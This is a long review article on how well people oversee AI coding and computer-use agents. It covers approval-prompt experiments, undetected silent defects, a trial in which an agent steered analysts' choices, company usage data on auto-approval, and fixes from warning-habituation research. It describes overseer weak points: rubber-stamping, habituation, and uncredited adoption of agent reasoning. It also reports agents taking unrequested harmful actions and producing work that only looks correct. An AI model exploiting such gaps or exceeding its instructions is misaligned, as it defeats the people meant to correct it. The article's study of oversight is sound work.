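The model's screening removed nearly half the requests but none of the overreaching ones. Going by the low-prevalence effect, the group that saw only the remaining requests should have blocked more, but it blocked slightly less. Its members spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw everything, though the remaining requests may have taken longer to read.

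This result is compatible with the research on rare targets, because overreaching actions made up at least 39% of the requests in every group, many times more than an overseer would normally see, and the supervised day took only a few minutes. But it is evidence against the assumption that people will use the attention they save on routine requests to judge the remaining ones better.

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The group that saw every action approved 40%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because cautious people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But the table counts those automatic refusals as blocked, and the rule writers still blocked the fewest. Yan also recruited some of the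 rule writers after random assignment had ended, which makes the difference less certain.

Yan describes a gap between stating a preference and committing to it. Alternatively, people who have written rules may feel protected by them and relax when a request appears, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so asking them whether they felt in control wouldn't have revealed that one design protected them less.

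Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, but 90% of the participants who were asked to approve the call did so, presumably because they thought it was helpful. Yan's blocking rate measures how strictly people held the assistant to its instructions. By contrast, hardly anyone would want to run the commands Anthropic planted.

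### Checking plans and finished work

An overseer can also review a whole plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that handled everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm.

The agent wrote a plan for each of six tasks. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws, such as putting two actions into one step when the agent could carry out only one per step and might skip the other. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent began, and others had to accept it. Separately, some participants approved each action as it came up, corrected it in words or specified a different one. For the others, the agent carried out the plan automatically.

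Editing plans and approving actions helped people fix flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. But it didn't improve their judgement of when to trust the agent, which He and colleagues measured by whether participants trusted flawless plans and results and distrusted flawed ones. They think this is probably because a plausible plan can persuade people even when it is wrong. Involvement also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

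The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is years old, and current agents make fewer and different mistakes. Reviewing their plans may be less necessary, but it probably isn't easier, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be in plans that look even more convincing.

Reviewing finished work has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a requirement, which participants could discover only by reading the code closely or testing it themselves. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

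Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Catch rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Catching defects may therefore depend more on knowing the work well than on being used to agents.

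Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they handed over defective code. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference must be the time it took to make the fix.

People who fixed a defect also spent more of the task not typing than those who didn't (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking. A product that treated constant activity as a sign of attention might therefore rate the less attentive people as more attentive. Gaze and heart rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups.

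The experiment also gives a hint of how long a visible failure keeps people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that difference is real, one correct task was enough to undo the effect of the failure. But the 11 tasks came from just six people, and another result in the paper implies that participants fixed 14 defects in these 35 tasks, not 13. Participants who hadn't yet seen a failure in that round fixed 39%, so seeing one had at most a modest benefit.

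They improved more clearly from the first half of the session to the second, from 28% to 51%. Between the halves they saw the results of their first three tasks, so they may have learned that passing the checks wasn't enough. Because every participant saw these results, practice could also explain the improvement. Such feedback is rare in ordinary work, where a developer may not discover a silent defect for months.

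Better displays haven't solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read its long list of steps and summaries missed small errors with large consequences. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. Saving time is useful, but people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may check less in future.

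In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less.

All these experiments use short, set tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the controlled research on oversight for relying on artificial verification and indirect measures. The way researchers define approval can also make the results harder to interpret. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use manipulative websites, and the researchers counted letting the playback continue as approval. This resembles how people oversee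 a running agent, but it doesn't distinguish agreement from inattention.

### Four decisions in an hour

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial that came close to testing whether having only a handful of important decisions is enough for an overseer to judge them independently. Anthropic announced the trial in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming co-operative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service raised farms' productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

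The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know about the flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

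The analysts chose the option the agent suggested 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined which option it suggested, the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. The analysts' choices therefore reflected the agent's suggestions much more than what the analysts would have decided alone.

The analysts made few decisions, so fatigue from answering requests can't explain this. They had also been trained for this kind of work and could ask as many questions as they liked. But in 77% of the decisions, the agent argued for its option before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many probably had no opinion yet, and the agent gave them one along with the reasons for it. Pausing for a decision gives people time to think, but they have little basis for disagreeing if all their information comes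 from the agent.

Forming an opinion first gave analysts only limited protection. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably make a difference. However, a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

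The analysts' explanations would have given a reviewer little warning. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. If an organisation asks overseers for a written reason with each approval, they may therefore repeat the agent's reasoning without attributing it to the agent.

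Both options in this trial were defensible, so going along with the agent wasn't a mistake and may even have been sensible. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and a median time of 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. The experiment doesn't show that analysts would have accepted a plain error from the agent. It used one task, with synthetic data from a field that was new to the analysts, and an agent instructed to take sides. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

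In ordinary use, an agent may lean one way even though nobody tells it which side to take. In experiments for Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), researchers ran an agent without telling it which side to take, and it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Thousands of overseers could therefore all end up with the model's preference while each believes they decided independently. The paper presents this as a problem for human oversight because people usually assume that experts still make the decisions that matter.

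A checkpoint at the end of the work would have come too late. The researchers also randomly assigned the agent's side on the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The sides it had taken on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The co-operative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, so a choice of measure or method that moved the estimate across that threshold could settle the recommendation before anyone asked the analyst for it.

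The researchers suggest that agents ask for the overseer's view before giving their own, or make the strongest case for each option, but did not test either approach. Asking first would at least provide a record of what the overseer thought beforehand, which would show how often the agent changes the overseer's mind. It would help less with the many decisions on which the overseer has no prior view.

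## Records and interviews from agents in everyday use

Companies that make agents have records of people supervising those agents in real work, over months and in far greater numbers than in any experiment. But nobody knows how many mistakes that work contained. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex) and describe the companies' own products.

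### How long agents run and how often they ask

For a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and this figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

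A session can include many turns, so short turns don't mean short sessions. A later Anthropic report on sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 found that the average user spent 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Most of that time went to brief exchanges, and long unattended stretches were still unusual.

People have since been giving agents bigger tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) sampled individual Codex users in May 2026. About 70% had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 26% at least one that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and an agent may finish the same work much faster.

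Anthropic's figures on approvals, published in August 2026, come from the last months before auto mode became the default.

| Claude Code users and sessions | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts switched off | 25% |
| Active command-line users with a rule letting some shell commands run unasked (June 2026) | 49.5% |
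| Users who had ever switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

Anthropic found that 5% of the rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out a large number of commands that ran without a prompt. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to its classifier, which gives these users a check they didn't have before.

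In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Much of that increase presumably comes from auto mode showing fewer prompts, so the figure measures a change in the product and is weak evidence of how closely people watch.

### Skilled monitoring or a retreat from checking

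Anthropic's February study also compared new and experienced users. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. The 25% reported in August averages over all users and counts only sessions that began with prompts off, so it doesn't mean that auto-approval had declined.

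Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. Users who approve every action can object when asked for approval and rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, and may have learned when that is likely. The Decoder, an AI news site, instead emphasized that experienced users give agents more freedom but intervene only slightly more often, still leaving 91% of turns uninterrupted.

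Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed seem to check selectively. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when necessary. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code, Zhou reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto verifies every action by hand when working on production infrastructure. Both sensibly save their attention for actions that are hard to undo. However, Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, and people describing their work for publication are likely to mention their better habits.

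The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns does not necessarily mean that experienced users monitor agents more closely. If their turns last 1.8 times as long as new users' turns, a constant rate of interruption per minute would produce roughly the same increase. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

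The people who auto-approve may also be different people from those who interrupt. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns run on auto-approval without interruption, and users interrupt 15% of the rest. The overall interruption rate would still be 9%.

The comparison also doesn't show how much any one person changed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

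On Anthropic's public API, human involvement was less common in complex work, appearing in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, so the lower rate could also be a reasonable adjustment, but it leaves less human involvement in the work where a mistake is probably hardest to spot.

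Deciding between the two readings would require a list of the actions that went wrong in auto-approved sessions, with the times of each action and any intervention. If experienced users are monitoring skilfully, they should interrupt soon after wrong actions and stop at least as many of them as people who approve every step do. If they have stopped checking, most wrong actions will finish without interruption, and users will mainly interrupt after visible trouble, such as an agent hanging. The comparison should follow the same people from their first sessions onwards, on tasks of similar difficulty.

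Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt agents is only a partial record, because it leaves out the times they should have interrupted and didn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee agents' actions. Counting approvals or interruptions would measure this poorly without an estimate of how many actions needed stopping.

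### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic compared the harm done under manual approval and in auto mode, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

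The result is consistent with the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But these percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even if both modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flag 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto-mode sessions might get more needless flags because they run longer. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions or the rate of flagging in either mode.

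Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and Kunsman does so. If others do too, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which would make manual mode look riskier. Longer auto-mode sessions would have the opposite effect, since they give the agent more chances to do harm.

A person may also not see every action in a manually approved session. Nearly half of users exempt some shell commands from approval, so the harmful command may have run under a rule without any prompt. That would still be a failure of manual approval as people use it, but it wouldn't show that someone read the command and allowed it.

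The grading may also favour auto mode. If the classifier mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one, the model that grades the session may make the same mistake and miss auto mode's failure.

Anthropic could have tested the two modes more fairly during the August rollout by switching the default for randomly chosen accounts a few weeks before the rest, then grading a random sample of all their sessions. The existing comparison gives some reason to doubt that ordinary manual approval protects people better than auto mode, but it doesn't show that manual approval is 2.6 times as dangerous.

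### More output than anyone can read

Agents now work more hours than the people supervising them, at least inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than humans. By June, the top 1% of Codex users at OpenAI were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour day. According to the fan-out formula, one person can manage that many agents only if each can work alone for at least six times as long as it needs attention.

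Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents need significant steering, but the figure can't show whether every intervention was necessary or how many failed tasks an intervention might have saved. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. These may include the hardest to oversee, because the person in charge may also have been unable to tell whether the result was right.

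*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' interactive hours at the company outnumbered employees' six to one in August 2026. It also estimates how long staff would need to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
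|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for prose but fast for checking code. Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, though, since many of its drafts and commands no longer matter an hour later. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2%. It therefore matters who picks that 2%, and often the agent will, through its summary of its own work.

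*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside the company, so permission prompts probably account for little of this waiting. The agents are more likely to be waiting for an answer or for their next task. Cutting permission prompts therefore doesn't end the demands on a person's attention, especially when that person is running several agents.

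Agents' messages may give little indication of which agent to deal with first. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared agents to children who show "the same level of concern" whether they need a juice box opened or are bleeding. An overseer who can't tell which message is urgent has to read them all.

Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, and the share of interactive sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some also have one agent sort other agents' requests or review their output. This saves attention, but a sorting mistake can keep a serious request from reaching a person.

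Faster output also means more work for reviewers. Suppose a firm's developers use AI to produce twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes), and the share later reverted stays the same. The number of reverted changes would still double, although it is good that the share didn't rise. Developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, so this number leaves out problems no one has noticed.

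Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written pull requests that larger public projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. For 44% of them, GitHub showed no human reviewer other than the author. The developer who ran the agent may well have read the change before merging it, but the median Codex change was merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read a large one.

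### What overseers say they do

Interviews can help explain what the records leave out. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Most were students, and four were working professionals.

Users described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was good. Another gave the agent a task, did something else, and came back only to inspect the result. A third watched YouTube while Codex worked.

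Some interviewees knew they were checking less, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only later, including one who started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. This makes it harder to use interviews to decide between the two readings of Anthropic's data, because users who sensibly stopped checking and users who stopped too soon may both say they trust an agent that works. People can also report only the lapses they eventually discovered.

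One participant said that even a long exchange can be mindless if the person only answers "yes" or "no" or says that something didn't work. The logs from the later experiment support this. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did at least one check beyond the one required. But only 35 of the tasks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what it meant. A company that counted checks would have recorded 92% of the tasks as reviewed, although participants fixed the defect in only 39%.

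Ordinary usage records have no equivalent of that 39%, because they usually show a mistake only when someone interrupts the agent, complains or reverts the work. A developer who stops nine mistakes in a month has caught 90% of them if the agent made ten and 9% if it made a hundred, but the log is the same in both cases.

Trends over time are just as ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that Claude needed less help. But staff could also have intervened less because they were paying less attention. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so it could have counted work that only looked finished.

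Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe mistakes that could easily have been absent from a usage record. They did fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. It didn't, but its output file was tidy and the values fell within the laboratory's tolerance.

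When the team checked how the agent had reached its results, they found it had used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Anyone who checked only the answer would have accepted it, and might then have used the same analysis on flies that were less alike.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The researcher first checked a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs should move in opposite phase, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is quick and doesn't require reading the whole log.

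Some mistakes can still go unnoticed. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. To find the mistake, someone has to know that the two languages differ and think to check.

Reading the full log is often impractical even for a small job. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At the reading speed used in Anthropic's estimate, a person would need 29 minutes to read the messages and find out how the agents got the answer.

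The biology team was also better placed than most overseers to find mistakes. Its job was to find them, it had expected results to compare with, and it had time to recheck work that had already passed. A scientist who only wanted the fly speeds would have had a plausible number and little reason to look further.

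## Trials of fewer requests, batches, breaks and shifts

Companies that build agents can choose how often an agent asks for approval, what the request looks like and when it appears, but not who oversees the agent. An employer can also limit how long one person supervises at a time. Researchers have tested all these changes on people, though mostly with security warnings, phone notifications, drug alerts and X-ray images of luggage.

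### Asking less often

According to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and automatically compare later warnings with that model. If a warning looks familiar, they respond from memory and pay it less attention. Fewer warnings should therefore slow this habituation, and longer gaps should let the mental model fade.

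In a 2014 experiment summarised by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box at one of four frequencies and then changed its message. The share who noticed the change immediately fell to about a third when the box had appeared more often. This supports asking for approval less often, although noticing that a message has changed is a different skill from judging whether a command is safe.

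The field trial by Vance and colleagues is less encouraging, because people habituated even when they saw only a few warnings a day. The researchers built an app store and told students it belonged to someone else. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The students had been told to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these rules.

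The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of forbidden apps fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. More than a third of all warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity can't explain the decline. The decline also counts against Turan's assumption that a reviewer with five requests a day reads each one carefully, because these students had about that many and knew the right answer.

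Habituation may be only part of the explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Refusing an app also meant finding another before they could finish the day's task. The result is still relevant to developers, who face similar incentives when a refusal holds up their work and most approvals turn out fine.

Hospitals have more experience than software companies in deciding which requests to drop, because prescribing software interrupts doctors so often. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals. At one, the software interrupted doctors in the same way for every risky drug combination. At the other, it blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted doctors for moderate ones and showed a note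 without interrupting for the rest. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 10% at the other.

For the most dangerous combinations, compliance was 100% with tiers and 34% without. The 100% doesn't measure doctors' attention, since the software didn't let them continue. But the 34% suggests that when an action is almost never acceptable, blocking it protects people better than asking about it. The study compared two hospitals that may have differed in other ways, and it measured compliance, which isn't always the right decision.

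Cutting the number of requests doesn't guarantee that people answer the remaining ones better. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, screening removed nearly half the requests, but people blocked no more overreaching actions than they did without it. The case for fewer requests is strongest where a rule can replace a person's decision.

### Changing how a request looks

If people stop attending to a request because it looks familiar, changing its appearance should help. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply after people had seen a warning twice. They designed a "polymorphic" warning, which keeps changing its appearance, and it held people's attention better in both a brain-scanning experiment and a mouse-tracking experiment.

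Vance and colleagues extended the scanning work to a full week, with 260 warnings a day. Attention declined over the week, though it partly recovered overnight and declined less when the warnings varied. But scanner experiments can't show whether people make safer decisions, and 260 warnings a day is far more than most people see.

The field trial did measure decisions. In it, 55 students saw a warning that always looked the same, and the other 47 saw one whose design changed at random. The researchers prepared 16 versions, half of them animated, and gave each student in the second group a new set of four every four days. Refusals of forbidden apps fell from 87% to 76% in that group, while the first group ended at 55%. By the end, students with varied warnings were accepting forbidden apps about half as often as the other students.

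This is one of the better results for any remedy, because the trial lasted three weeks and people used their own phones. But the analysis covered only warnings with forbidden permissions, so it doesn't show whether the students also refused harmless apps more often. Three weeks may also be too short for people to get used to the variation itself, whereas a developer who sees an agent's requests for years would eventually see every version.

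The main drawback is that random changes annoy the overseer without giving any information about the action, as when a request jiggles before a routine test run. It might work better to vary a request when its content is unusual, for example by highlighting the destination the first time an agent tries to send data to a new address. The trial didn't test this, and it would require software that can recognise unusual content.

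An easier variation is to move the buttons. In a 2007 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when the position of its buttons changed at random. Moving the buttons disrupts the habit of pressing the same key, but it slows every answer and could cause some wrong presses.

Time away from warnings helped too. In the field trial, the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings. That would raise a 60% chance of refusal to about 77%. The estimate is imprecise, and it reached statistical significance only on a one-sided test. The recovery was also too small to stop attention from declining over the three weeks.

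### Asking at a better moment

People have to divide their attention when a request arrives during other work. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) scanned people who received security messages while doing another task. According to a passage quoted in The Register (2016), multitasking substantially reduced the brain's response to the message, and a larger reduction predicted that people would disregard it. The response in one region involved in memory wasn't reduced when the message came immediately after the other task.

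Professional Security's *Messages that pop up* reports that 87% of people ignored messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. People paid the most attention after watching a video, while waiting for a page to load, or after finishing with a website. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, the researchers worked with Google Chrome engineers to find such moments.

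Ignoring an approval request is usually safe, because the agent just waits. The danger is that busy developers will approve it to make it go away. The timing studies suggest that they will take in less of the request, but don't measure how often people approve something harmful as a result.

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that monitors a person's computer activity and automatically holds each notification until the next breakpoint, a natural boundary between two pieces of work. Switching from editing code to testing it is a small breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project to play music is a large one. Earlier experiments found that interruptions were less disruptive at larger breakpoints.

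Iqbal and Bailey cite an experiment in which interruptions in the middle of a task made people take up to 27% longer and make up to twice as many errors. Other studies found that people needed 10 to 25 minutes to get back to interrupted work. In Iqbal and Bailey's own test of automatic scheduling, *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (2007), people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. The software detected breakpoints reasonably well but was worse at telling large ones from small ones, so it couldn't reliably wait for the best moments.

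The errors in these studies were in the work that the notification interrupted, so the studies provide little evidence about whether people judge the notification itself better. A developer with other work to do should at least be less tempted to dismiss a request if they finish a paragraph before reading it. The agent would wait longer, but agents at Anthropic already spend most of their sessions waiting for people, so another few minutes may not matter much.

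A good time to interrupt the developer may be a bad point in the agent's work. If the agent is halfway through moving the customer records, the developer may find it easier to judge the result once a whole table is finished. Ideally, a request would come when both had reached a stopping point, but *Oasis* covers only the person's stopping points.

### Holding requests back for a batch

Batching goes further by presenting several requests together. Suppose a developer needs five minutes to remember what an agent is doing and one minute to judge each request. Twelve requests take 72 minutes if they arrive separately but 27 minutes in three batches of four, because the developer recalls the context only three times. Related actions can also be easier to judge together. Reading a customer file and then opening a connection to an outside server looks like a leak, though each action may look harmless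 on its own.

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested batching on 237 smartphone owners in India. After a normal week, an app randomly gave each person one of four notification schedules for two weeks: as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. People could still open any app to check for messages.

| Average score or count | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
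|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1–5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress that day (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt productive that day (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

Receiving notifications in three batches a day improved attention and perceived productivity and reduced stress. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other statistically significant benefit. People who got no notifications were no more attentive than usual and felt more anxious, perhaps because they worried about what they were missing. This is weak evidence against removing requests entirely, although hearing nothing from an agent may worry people less than hearing nothing from friends.

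All of these results except the unlocks are self-reported. About a third of the participants dropped out or answered too few surveys, though dropout was similar with and without the changed schedules. Fitz and colleagues compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

An agent would also lose more time under the schedule that worked. Suppose it starts just after 9 am and needs four approvals, each of which depends on the one before. If it can ask only at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm, it gets the fourth approval at 3 pm the next day, 30 hours after it started. Batching is practical only when the agent can work on something else while it waits, or when the requests don't depend on each other.

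The greater danger is that one approval covers the whole batch. If a batch of twelve actions has a single "approve" button and one action is bad, refusing the batch also holds up the eleven harmless ones, which gives the overseer a reason to want more evidence before objecting. Letting overseers refuse individual actions removes that reason, but they will still be tempted to skim the list and accept everything.

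The rarity of harmful actions might instead favor reviewing in batches. If one action in a hundred is harmful and the harmful ones fall at random, about 11% of batches of twelve contain at least one. Searching a batch should therefore feel more worthwhile to the overseer than searching a single action. But the overseer would have to find the harmful action among eleven harmless ones, and it's unclear which effect would be stronger.

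Neither the notification trial nor the breakpoint studies measured how many errors people catch in batched approvals. The closest evidence comes from reviews of finished work, which are effectively batches. Participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects, but no one reviewed the same changes one at a time for comparison.

### Breaks and limits on shifts

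Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour away from the clock, but much shorter breaks may also help. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, Ariga and Lleras (2011) had 84 people watch a screen for slightly shortened lines. One group had also memorised some digits and had to respond if they appeared, which happened only twice in the session. That group's performance held steady while the others' declined. Ariga and Lleras argued that people lose track of a goal they pursue without interruption, and that briefly switching to another goal restores the first.

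If a brief break from watching restores attention, a rare approval request might itself keep an overseer alert. Helton and Russell disputed the finding that such breaks help in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012). In *Rest is best* (2015), they found that rest restored performance better than switching to another task, as one would expect if watching uses up a limited resource. A few seconds spent on something else is therefore an unreliable remedy, and the evidence for rest is much stronger.

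EU aviation security rules normally require people who review X-ray images of cabin baggage to stop for at least 10 minutes after 20 minutes of continuous review. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, examined records from a working airport, where software inserts images of fake threats into the stream of bags. Detection declined after about ten minutes when bags came quickly, which suggests that a fixed limit may be too long at busy times and unnecessary at quiet ones.

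Other evidence suggests that a 20-minute limit is too cautious. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested professional screeners for an hour and found no clear drop in performance. But those screeners knew they were taking part in a study, whereas the airport records came from ordinary work. The workloads also differed, which may help explain the different results.

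Air traffic control allows longer stretches. Britain's scheme for regulating controllers' hours limited them to two hours on duty before a 30-minute break. It was meant to prevent fatigue, and controllers are busy talking to pilots and directing aircraft for much of that time. Neither limit transfers directly to someone who watches an agent do nearly everything.

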